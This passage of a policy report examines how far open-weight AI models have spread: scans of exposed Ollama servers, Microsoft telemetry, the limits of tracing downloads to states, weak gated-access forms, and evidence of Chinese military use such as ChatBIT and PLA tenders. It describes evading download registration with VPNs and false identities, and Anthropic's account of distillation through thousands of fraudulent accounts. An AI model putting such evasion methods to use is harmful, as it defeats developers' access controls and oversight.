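Researchers can also scan the internet for models that are already running. Most of these scans search for Ollama, which is both a free program for running open models and a site for downloading them. The scanner tries to connect to addresses on port 11434, the numbered channel that Ollama uses by default. If Ollama responds, the scanner can retrieve the names, sizes and quantisation of the machine's models without a password. It then looks up the address in a geolocation database.

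By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and the owner has to change a setting to open it to the internet (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*). Scans therefore find an unusual minority of users, those who opened their servers by mistake or on purpose.

Over 293 days, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 machines running Ollama in 130 countries. China had a little over 30% of them, followed by the United States and Germany, according to The Hacker News (2026). Within each country, the machines cluster around data centres. Beijing had 30% of the machines in China, and Virginia, where cloud companies have many of their servers, had 18% of those in the United States.

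The total is much larger than the number of machines that were open on any one day. About 36% appeared only once in the period, while a core of about 23,000 machines produced roughly three quarters of the observations. Some machines may also be counted more than once, because scans normally identify a machine by its address and many internet providers change their customers' addresses. A home computer that received a new address every week could count as 42 machines over 293 days. SentinelLABS classified 56% of the machines as on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections, so repeat counting could inflate the totals of countries where addresses change often.

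A larger scan put the countries in the opposite order. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) used April 2025 data from FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. It found 320,102 services, of which 111,728 (35%) were in the United States and 56,593 (18%) in China. The search covered 15 kinds of software, and Ollama accounted for fewer than half of the results. Another 24,531 were Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that many people use without any language model.

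Many of the addresses are also weak evidence of where a model runs. About 66,000 belonged to Akamai and Cloudflare, whose networks relay traffic between websites and their visitors, so the machine behind the address could be in another country. One domain had 6,206 services on two addresses. Hou and colleagues attribute such clusters to automated hosting that reuses templates, but it is unlikely that each entry was a separate working model.

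Decoys are another possible reason for the high American figure. In a one-day snapshot from September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 machines that appeared to run Ollama, over half of them on one of Amazon's networks. More than 70% of the machines on that network offered at least 49 services, while none at the German hosting company Hetzner offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. It removed every machine with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. Only 1,500 of those answered when Censys asked their models a simple question.

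Hou and colleagues found 88,257 services on Amazon's networks. The United States led China by 55,135 services, so decoys could explain that whole lead if most of the services on Amazon's networks were decoys in the United States. The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated that 2.8% of their results were wrong, but a decoy that imitates Ollama well might pass this check. SentinelLABS does not mention removing decoys either.

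Choosing a different search engine can change the total even more. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* used Shodan, a competitor of Censys and FOFA, and found just over 1,100 Ollama servers, about a fifth of them actively hosting models. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* dates that scan to September 2025 and gives the exact number as 1,139. The same query returned over 25,000 servers in April 2026, including about 7,600 in the European Union. Better recognition of Ollama by Shodan could explain most of this 22-fold increase, because Censys found 21,100 machines in September 2025, so Shodan must have been missing a great many. insecurestack accepts that Shodan's recognition had improved but argues that this cannot explain the increase.

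| Scan | Date | What it counted | Total | Leading country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Services from 15 kinds of software | 320,102 (155,423 Ollama) | United States |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Ollama servers on Shodan | 1,139 | Not given here |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Ollama machines, before and after removing likely decoys | 21,100 and 10,600 | Not given here |
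| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Ollama machines seen at least once | 175,108 | China |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers on Shodan | Over 25,000 | China |

None of these scans can find a model behind a firewall, on a phone or on an isolated network. A country's share of exposed servers also depends on how carefully its users configure their machines. If one country has twice as many Ollama users as another, but they are half as likely to leave their servers exposed, a scan will find the same number of servers in both.

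### What usage telemetry measures

Microsoft estimates AI use by country from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions.

These figures measure use of a service. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's researchers identify visits to 19 AI sites and apps, including DeepSeek. The count therefore includes people who use DeepSeek's free chatbot but have no copy of any model, and it misses people who run a DeepSeek model in Ollama unless they also use one of the listed services.

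The researchers estimate the share of a country's working-age population that uses AI by multiplying three numbers:

share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × adjustment for mobile use.

Many people refuse to send telemetry. Where the share who agree is below the global average, the researchers mix the country's own figure with the worldwide one:

adjusted figure = w × country's figure + (1 − w) × worldwide figure,

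where w is the country's rate of agreement divided by the global average rate. Suppose that people in one country agree a quarter as often as the average, and that 8% of those observed use AI, compared with 20% worldwide. The adjusted figure is 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 20% = 17%, most of which comes from data about other countries.

Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in Russia and Iran, and partly limited in China, which are among the places where Microsoft reports the strongest use of DeepSeek. Microsoft's report does not explain how it calculated DeepSeek's shares, outsiders cannot check the company's data, and Microsoft sells a competing chatbot. The general pattern is still plausible, because American AI services restrict access in several of these countries. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that DeepSeek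 is often popular where it is the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

A model can also have a high market share in a country but few users. Misra and colleagues estimate that 7.6% of working-age people in Belarus used AI in the first half of 2025. If DeepSeek's 56% market share there is a share of users, about 4% of working-age Belarusians used DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek-R1 by each measure

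DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. When downloads are classified by the developer's country, every download of R1 counts as Chinese. R1 was the most downloaded recent model in Longpre and colleagues' ranking for the year to August 2025. It had 2.8% of total downloads, all of which counted toward China's 17.1%.

No published figures divide R1's downloads by the downloader's country, so this example is hypothetical. A German carmaker downloads R1 once through its gateway in Frankfurt and uses Dragonfly to copy it to 200 servers in four countries. A researcher in Shanghai downloads it through a VPN server in Japan, and another in Beijing gets it from ModelScope. Hugging Face's log would show one downloader in Germany, one in Japan and none in China, although there would be 200 copies in four countries and two more in China.

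For its snapshot, Censys asked models to repeat their prompt, and about one answer in eight identified the model as DeepSeek-R1. Most of these were probably not the full model. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 336 gigabytes even at four bits each, and only 0.35% of the running models that Censys found were larger than 100 gigabytes. DeepSeek also released much smaller models under the R1 name, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. These fit on an ordinary computer, and a scan that sorts models by architecture may list them as Qwen or Llama. Censys did not publish which countries the answers came from.

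Telemetry shows a much larger effect. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of working-age people in China who use AI rose from 8% to 20%, or more than 195 million people, after DeepSeek's launch. Nearly all of them could have used the chatbot without downloading any weights. Microsoft's figure for Belarus likewise counts somebody there who asks DeepSeek's chatbot a question as a local user, although the model runs on DeepSeek's own servers.

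## Why a download can rarely be traced to a state

A hub's log can place a downloader in a country, subject to the geolocation errors already described. Naming a state as the downloader takes much more evidence, because anyone in that country could have made the download. Attribution means judging, with a stated confidence, which person, organisation or state is behind an act. Investigators developed attribution methods mainly for computer break-ins, and these methods work much less well for downloads.

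### From a request to an order

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three questions about an attack: which machine it came from, who was at the keyboard, and who was ultimately responsible. In his invented example, an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The man controlling her computer is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about the San Francisco site, but neither of them mentioned hacking. An investigator could blame someone in any of four countries, depending on how far they traced the attack.

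For a download, the full chain is:

request → internet address → account or machine → person → organisation → state tasking

Tasking here means that a state body asked for the copy. Each step can fail:

- **Request to address.** The log reliably records an address, but it may belong to a VPN or a rented cloud machine.
- **Address to account or machine.** Lin points out that an internet provider may share one address among many customers, and may soon delete its records of who was using which address. A provider in another country may also refuse to hand them over.
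- **Account or machine to person.** Knowing that an address belongs to George does not show that George pressed the keys. A whole research group may also use one hub account.
- **Person to organisation.** A contractor may have a defence ministry and a supermarket as clients. A professor at a university with military ties may run civilian and military projects on the same server.
- **Organisation to state tasking.** Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), in *Stateless Attribution*, note that a government may order an attack, encourage it, or know about it and look away. Downloads have an extra difficulty, because state employees also use models privately. An intelligence officer who downloads Qwen at home to help with a child's homework is not acquiring it for the service.

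Small doubts at each step add up. If an investigator is 90% sure of each of the five steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% per step, it is about 33%.

Sometimes no record connects a download to the state that ends up with the model. For example, a student might download a model for a thesis and, a year later, give a copy on a hard disk to a former classmate at a military institute. The hub's log would have one entry, correctly traceable to a student with no state connection, and no record of the second copy.

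Investigators have more evidence to examine after a break-in than after a download. Davis and colleagues list the malware, the servers that control it, the attackers' working hours, and the choice of victim. A downloader leaves a request that looks like everyone else's. Lin also observes that an investigation usually begins because a computer has behaved abnormally. When somebody downloads a public model, the hub is working as intended, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

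### Twenty downloads in half a million

Suppose a model has 500,000 downloads, roughly what Hugging Face recorded for GLM-5.2 in its first month, and a state service made 20 of them. An analyst looks for a warning sign, such as a request from a network that defence institutes are known to use. The sign appears for 90% of the state's downloads and 1% of the rest.

It will flag 18 of the state's 20 downloads. It will also flag 1% of the other 499,980, which is about 5,000. The probability that a flagged download is the state's is therefore

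18 ÷ (18 + 5,000) ≈ 0.4%.

The warning sign raises the probability that a download came from a state about 90-fold, from 0.004% to about 0.36%. But an analyst who accused the owner of a flagged address because the sign "catches 90% of state downloads" would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last two state downloads. If the sign appeared for only 0.01% of the other downloads, it would produce about 50 false alarms, and the probability that a flagged download was a state's would rise to 18 ÷ 68, or about 26%. To reach 95%, the analyst could have only about one false alarm in the half million downloads.

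Real analysts are worse off because they know none of these numbers. If the state had made 200 downloads, 3.5% of the downloads flagged by the original warning sign would be the state's. If it had made two, the figure would be 0.04%. That share depends on how many downloads the state made, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. There is also no public collection of confirmed state downloads that could be used to measure how often such downloads show the sign.

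A second sign can help if it is independent of the first. Suppose it appears for half of the state's downloads and 0.5% of the others. Nine state downloads and about 25 others would then show both signs, so the probability that a download with both came from the state is again about 26%. But signs often occur together for reasons unrelated to the state. If the first is a network in a particular city and the second is activity during that city's working hours, many of the 5,000 false alarms will show both. If half of them do, there will be about 2,500 false alarms and nine true ones, and the probability will still be 0.4%.

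The probability rises most when investigators start with a small group of suspects. Suppose an informant reports that one of 40 accounts at an institute downloaded the model for an intelligence service. If the 90% and 1% rates still hold within the institute, a flagged account has about a 70% chance of being the right one. A sign based on the institute's own network would not help, because all 40 accounts would have it. A signed contract or payment record that names the model could raise the probability further, since civilian users almost never have such documents.

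Companies that host models can gather evidence over a longer period. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It had over 16 million exchanges to examine. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. On this basis Anthropic named each company "with high confidence". The announcement describes the evidence without reproducing it, so readers have to trust a competitor of the accused. Even if every detail is right, the evidence points to companies and does not show that a government instructed them. Somebody who downloads open weights once and then runs them privately leaves far less evidence.

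### What a registration form adds

Some publishers require users to identify themselves and accept terms before downloading a model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users who request access share their username and email address with the publisher, who can add other fields, such as employer and country. The publisher can download a list of everyone who requested access, with the time of each request. By default the site approves requests automatically, so nobody reads the answers before the download starts.

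Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* has fields for legal name, date of birth, country, organisation and job title. Users of the first LLaMA models promised, under Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, that they were not in a place under comprehensive sanctions or on a restricted-party list, and that they would not disguise their location.

An honest answer on such a form is good evidence. Suppose that five of the 20 state downloads come from people who truthfully name their service, and that five other applicants claim to work for one as a joke. Half of the declared state affiliations would then be genuine, which is far better than the result from the warning sign. But the other 15 state downloads would be among the 499,990 applicants who declared no such affiliation. The probability that any one of these applicants is downloading for a state would fall only from 0.004% to 0.003%, so a blank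 or civilian answer does almost nothing to rule out a state download.

An applicant can easily lie about their identity and location. They need only a free email address, a plausible name and a few minutes, and can use a VPN to make their IP address match the country they declare. Lying is riskier for a company with offices and customers in the United States, because a false declaration could later help the publisher prove a breach of its terms. An intelligence service that already works under false names has little to fear from a licence dispute.

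Manual approval mostly affects applicants who answer truthfully. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, an applicant asks Meta to reconsider its refusal to grant access to an image model. The applicant had declared an affiliation with Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese university known for defence research, and described the work as non-commercial research on robots. The post gives no reason for the refusal, so the affiliation may not have been the cause. Someone at the same university would have avoided the question by naming a different employer. Refused applicants can also go elsewhere, as a reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* suggests to a user Meta had turned down.

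The form also identifies only the person who fills it in. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, but an organisation can route its staff's downloads through its own storage. JFrog's *How to download private/gated models from Artifactory using HuggingFace Repositories* explains how to do this for gated models. Once one employee has been granted access, colleagues may be able to get the files internally without the publisher learning their names.

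### Serial numbers and site visits

Governments already try to find out who ends up with sensitive exports. The US Bureau of Industry and Security calls its inspections end-use checks, and makes most of them after delivery. Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Specialists go through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out high-risk shipments.
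2. An export control officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as intended.
3. The specialists rate the check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete it, for instance because the buyer refused entry.
4. After an unfavourable or unverified result, the specialists are supposed to put the buyer on a watch list, and an unfavourable one should also lead to an investigation.

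The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that this kind of monitoring depends on physical things, such as serial numbers, storage sites and inspectors' visits. It was criticising the controls on Anthropic's hosted models, for which the company has at most a user's email address, internet address and registration form. Ungated open models may not require users to fill in a form at all.

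A deeper problem is that models can be copied. An officer can confirm that none of a buyer's 100 servers has gone to an army by counting them and checking their serial numbers. But an army may have a model even if the officer finds it on a laboratory's computer, because the laboratory keeps its own copy when it passes one on. The files are identical and have no serial numbers to check. Finding a copy would also achieve little, because once a model is public, as RAND (2024) puts it, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it".

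Checks on physical goods also miss a great deal. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General counted 642 post-delivery checks on 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one in 14,600. Of these checks, 99 were still open in the Bureau of Industry and Security's system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Officials had also failed to put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory cases on the watch list. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, even bulky goods can reach a forbidden buyer under another company's name.

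The bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, it would need more than two and a half years to inspect everyone behind the 5,018 flagged downloads of a single model in the earlier example. It would also have no serial numbers to look for during those inspections.

### How analysts state their confidence

American intelligence analysts express doubt in two ways. The first is to state how likely something is, using fixed terms. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, gives each term a probability range. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%. The lowest term, "almost no chance", means 1–5%. In the example, a 26% chance that a flagged download is a state's would be "unlikely", while a 0.4% chance would fall below the scale.

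The second is confidence, meaning how good the basis for the judgement is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The 0.4%, for example, is calculated exactly, but from an assumed 20 state downloads. An analyst who had only guessed at that number should express low confidence in the result.

Security companies have borrowed the system. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence requires consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps, though Sophos warns that such judgements can still be wrong. Low confidence generally means that the information is fragmentary, old or poorly corroborated.

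Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also sets minimum evidence for each stage of an attribution. It normally requires at least two related events before it groups them into a cluster of activity. It then watches the cluster for at least six months before treating it as the work of a single group, unless it has an exceptional amount of data. To name the group, it requires high confidence and strong evidence from multiple reliable sources. It grades each source from A to F for reliability and each piece of information from 1 to 6 for credibility, and it treats internet addresses as weak long-term evidence because they change quickly. Under these standards, a single download would not normally be enough to start a cluster. The hub's log might be graded A for reliability, but only as evidence that a request arrived.

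Two agencies that both report "moderate confidence" that a state holds a model may mean different things. In a 2019 paper that the government released five years later, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, noted that ODNI's directive never defined high, moderate or low confidence. Agencies therefore applied different criteria, and many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also mentions the October 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong and did not explain its confidence levels.

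### Evidence the public cannot see

An intelligence agency can start from evidence other than the hub's log. It may learn from an informant inside a foreign service, or by reading the service's messages, that an officer told an engineer to obtain a certain model. It may then never need to find the request among the 500,000 downloads. Lin mentions reports that the United States had already placed monitoring tools in systems that North Korea might use, and that these tools helped it attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Similar monitoring could reveal a transfer of weights.

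The claim that downloads cannot be traced therefore holds only for outsiders and for anyone working mainly from download records. Some governments may well know of particular cases, and their silence is not evidence that they don't. For example, observers widely blamed China for stealing millions of US federal personnel records, but the US government had still not publicly accused it when Davis and colleagues wrote in 2017.

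Secret access has limits too. An agency needs an informant or an intercept in place beforehand, and it has many targets that matter more than a free file. It can also misread what it collects, as the Iraq estimate showed.

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a secret judgement is sound, because governments withhold evidence to protect their sources. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some official accusations mention evidence and few give a level of confidence or likelihood. In January 2017 the US government published its conclusion that Russia had interfered in the previous year's election. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, the details behind this conclusion were presumably in the classified version. Davis and colleagues add that officials often publicise attributions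 for political reasons. A government that wants to restrict open models would have a political reason to announce that a rival's army had one.

Private companies can sometimes check claims about who was behind a break-in. After hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in 2015 and posted slogans supporting Islamic State, many people blamed that group. French investigators and the security company FireEye later linked the attack to Russian hackers, with FireEye relying on the malware, servers and timestamps. A company investigating a quiet download would have no comparable evidence to examine.

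Outsiders can still consider how specific an accusation is. If a government names the unit, the model version and the approximate date, a leaked document or a former employee may later contradict it. The statement that "foreign intelligence services have obtained open-weight models" is too vague to be contradicted this way, and it is very likely true because the files are free and the services have good reason to try them.

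## How military and intelligence use of open models has come to light

The evidence is more specific for a few states. Chinese military researchers have published journal articles about their work with open models, military buyers have named models in purchase notices, and Ukrainian investigators have examined malware that relied on one. News reports tend to describe all of this as an army "using" a model, which could mean anything from translating text to choosing bombing targets.

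### Five stages

A state body can be involved with a model in five ways, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Access through a service. Its staff send questions to a model on somebody else's servers, and the weights stay there.
2. Possession of weights. It has a working copy that it can run without help from the developer or a hosting company. Coming to hold such a copy is called acquisition.
3. Adaptation. Its engineers or contractors alter the model, for example by fine-tuning it on military texts.
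4. Deployment. Its staff can use the model in their ordinary work, on a system that somebody maintains for them. A laboratory demonstration is not enough.
5. Use in an operation. The model's output contributes to a particular real act, such as a break-in or an air strike. Exercises don't count.

These steps don't have to happen in order. An intelligence service can use a hosted model in an operation without ever having the weights, or deploy a downloaded model without adapting it. If a contractor runs a model on its own servers and gives an army a login, the army can use the model while the contractor keeps the weights. An army laboratory could also download many models and never use them.

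NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report, is mostly about what states might do. It lists target recognition, signal detection, combat simulation and drone swarms among the tasks that foreign military and intelligence researchers could try with American open models. These models are cheap and can run where network connections are poor. The chapter says some foreign actors were already experimenting with them, but names none. It also acknowledges that American developers cannot tell when or how anyone uses their models this way, because the models run locally, and that the marginal risk to military and intelligence research is unknown.

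### ChatBIT

In November 2024, the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a Chinese paper from that June. The paper's six researchers included staff of two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights to answer military questions and process intelligence, and named it ChatBIT.

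Fine-tuning a model in this way normally requires the weights, so if the researchers described their work honestly, the paper is strong evidence that someone in the group had a copy and adapted it. It is slightly weaker evidence that the PLA itself had a copy, because researchers from two universities also took part and the files, only about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, could have been on a university server.

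Nothing in the reporting places ChatBIT at a later stage. The researchers did not specify whether anyone had put it into service, and they described strategic planning and command decisions as future applications. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, adds that the same paper called current language models unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence because they hallucinate. ("Open-source" here refers to intelligence from public sources such as news sites, and has nothing to do with open models.)

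Claims about ChatBIT's quality are hard to interpret. According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers found that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* restated this as ChatBIT itself having about 90% of GPT-4's capabilities.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the work had achieved much. The researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch. In the fingerprint tests described earlier, researchers changed models noticeably with datasets about half the size of ChatBIT's. But fine-tuning on this scale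 mostly teaches a model a subject and a manner of answering, so she was probably right that ChatBIT was not a large improvement on Llama.

It is also unclear which Llama model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B and say Meta released it in February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. Haver calls it Llama 13B. Neither account explains how the researchers got the files. If the model was Llama 2, they could have obtained it by accepting terms that they then broke. If it was the first LLaMA, which Meta offered only to approved researchers, they may have used a leaked copy.

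Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy did ban military use and espionage. But Pomfret and Pang note that Meta has few ways to enforce such terms on public models, and the company learned nothing from ChatBIT's existence that would help it recover the copy.

### Other papers and patents

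Pomfret and Pang also describe a paper by researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, on using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming, and another on using Llama in "intelligence policing". Military researchers write about closed models too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that one PLA unit trained a domestic model on GPT-3.5's summaries of software code. This is distillation, which does not involve copying weights.

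Papers about DeepSeek's models are more numerous but often give less evidence of who has a copy. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, summarises several. Experts at a PLA artillery academy reportedly considered DeepSeek-R1 too large for small drones and vehicles, and preferred the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion weights, so anyone who had downloaded them would have seen that they were about the same size. The mistake may have come from translation or confusion with DeepSeek's smaller models, but it shows how easily someone can write about a model's military uses without having run it.

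The same study has better evidence of everyday use. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said publicly in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. He was in a position to know, but it is unclear from his statement whether the team had its own copy or used a hosted service. The statement is therefore good evidence of access and perhaps of deployment.

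Patent applications give more technical detail but weaker evidence that the systems they describe exist. Haver describes an October 2024 application by a research academy of Norinco, a state-owned arms company. The inventors proposed to further train a military language model based on ChatGLM, an open model family from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The training data would cover five kinds of intelligence, including human-source reports and intercepted signals, and military specialists would check the training examples. The finished model was meant to help with every step of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to evaluating the results.

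Chinese authorities granted the patent in May 2025. Inventors can patent a design without putting it into service, so the patent is evidence of a plan to adapt an open model. If Norinco did build the model, the secret training data would be a strong reason to keep it on a closed network, where outsiders could not test it.

A patent application that names a model doesn't show that the applicant has a copy of it. In September 2024 the Academy of Military Science's Systems Engineering Institute applied to patent a method for summarising public information. Its application mentions Llama, ChatGPT, Claude and several Chinese models, along with Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. DeepMind described those three in papers but never released their weights, so the institute is very unlikely to have downloaded them. Inventors list well-known models as examples of what their method could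 work with, so counting every named model as a copy would greatly overestimate how many the PLA has.

Haver judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" used models from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others in intelligence tools. This judgement is reasonable where it rests on papers such as the one about ChatBIT. However, it covers closed models as well as open ones, and a tool that has been built may still be far from deployment.

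### What the PLA asks companies to build

The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, or tenders, on a procurement website, and researchers in Washington have collected thousands of them. A tender shows what a unit wanted, an award shows that a company agreed to supply it, and a record of delivery would show that the unit received something. Most of the published evidence about open models consists of tenders.

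Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defence-industry procurement documents by late May 2025, the earliest from February, the month after R1's release. A Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld counted a dozen PLA tenders that year indicating the use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents in six months. These totals are not directly comparable, because Haver's includes repeated references to the same document and Reuters counted only the tenders it had seen.

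All the counts of notices requesting DeepSeek are small relative to the total. According to Cheung and Lau, the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. If 90 of those were requests for DeepSeek, that would be one in 50,000. The proportion doesn't indicate how much the PLA uses DeepSeek, because the total includes many purchases unrelated to AI, such as boots and spare parts, and the PLA's most secret projects are unlikely to appear on a public website.

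In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick draw on records of requests collected at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In August 2025, one PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Another request was for software to control a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for DeepSeek to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

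A laboratory's request from May 2025 gives a clearer idea of what it meant to do with the weights. It wanted 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. At 16 bits per weight, the two models need about

(70 + 32) × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes ≈ 204 gigabytes,

and 16 standard H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run both models on site and probably to fine-tune them too. The laboratory therefore intended to possess the weights, if it did not already. McFaul and Bresnick do not report whether it got the chips, which US export controls restrict.

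"DeepSeek-70B" is probably one of the smaller R1 models, which DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. If so, a PLA laboratory requested a derivative of an American model, and Meta's ban on military use would presumably apply. A search of the tenders for "Llama" would miss the request.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the investigation's procurement evidence. An October 2024 notice requested Zhipu AI's GLM models for a military office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system whose developers would use both Qwen and DeepSeek. In July, it sought a locally run DeepSeek or Qwen model to help doctors write medical records.

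The most useful notice for tracking copies dates from May. It required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models to work entirely on an internal military network with no internet access. A hosted service can't meet that condition, so if a supplier met it, the PLA must have local copies of all four. But the notice was a request for comments, which comes even before a tender. It is strong evidence that the PLA intended to acquire such a system, but not evidence that anyone delivered one.

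Adding up notices from several reports risks counting the same project more than once. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from Anhui Province for a cyber range (a network on which staff practise attack and defence) that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS describes a notice dated 10 July for a cyber range with DeepSeek and the same two functions. These may be separate purchases, or the PLA may have advertised one project twice. IANS also reports that the committees identified no military use of DeepSeek in a live operation.

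### From a request to a working system

Some requests did lead to contracts. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts for tools that include DeepSeek. One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, mainly sells computers built around Huawei's chips. In its wider study of military AI contracts, CSET similarly found that close to three quarters of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership. This makes it even harder to trace a download to a military from a log, because the company that downloads the weights for an army may look like any other software firm.

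A contract award does not guarantee that a system will be delivered or work well. Reuters could not determine whether the PLA received the robot dogs it had sought in an earlier AI tender. Cheung and Lau report that pilots of some DeepSeek systems are under way, but that PLA experts disagree about the model's usefulness. Their doubts include overly aggressive suggestions about targets, varying response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Chinese police forces have adopted DeepSeek less widely than the military has. Most of their projects are still pilots, and they mainly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

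Evidence becomes scarcer still when the question is about intelligence work. Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, Haver identified only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence purposes, and another 15 that were plausible but unconfirmed. The three were:

- a service for collecting and analysing internet data, with an unnamed large model to answer questions and write reports;
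- a system to detect early signs of disease outbreaks, also with an unnamed model;
- document-processing tools for a state shipbuilding institute, which had to support answers "based on an OpenAI interface".

None of these specifies an open-weight model. Haver thinks the shipbuilding institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but it may have wanted only software that uses the same interface format as OpenAI's. Many programs for running open models copy that format so that existing software will work with them.

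The best evidence that Chinese military intelligence uses DeepSeek comes from TRS, a Chinese data company that sells to the military. TRS reported that it had built its own model on a DeepSeek model, including a version for open-source intelligence. Its 2024 annual report lists "multiple defense departments", the PLA's National Defence University and its National University of Defence Technology among that version's customers. Haver therefore considers it likely that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence. A listed company takes some risk if it invents customers in an annual report, but it also benefits from impressive ones, and Haver warns that such companies have reason to exaggerate how well their products work. The customers probably use the model, but it is less certain that they hold the weights, because they may only have accounts on a system that TRS runs.

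CSET's researchers sometimes claim more than their records support. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that there is "little doubt" that the PLA is moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI, and they write of the PLA "deploying" commercial language models. Their admission that public tenders don't support comprehensive claims about adoption is safer to quote. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) acknowledge this limit in their title, *China's Military AI Wish List*, since requests show what the PLA wants rather than what it has adopted. The thousands of requests they studied also end on 31 December 2024, just before the rush for DeepSeek began, so readers can't use them to estimate how far it went.

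### Visits to Zhipu and a State Department claim

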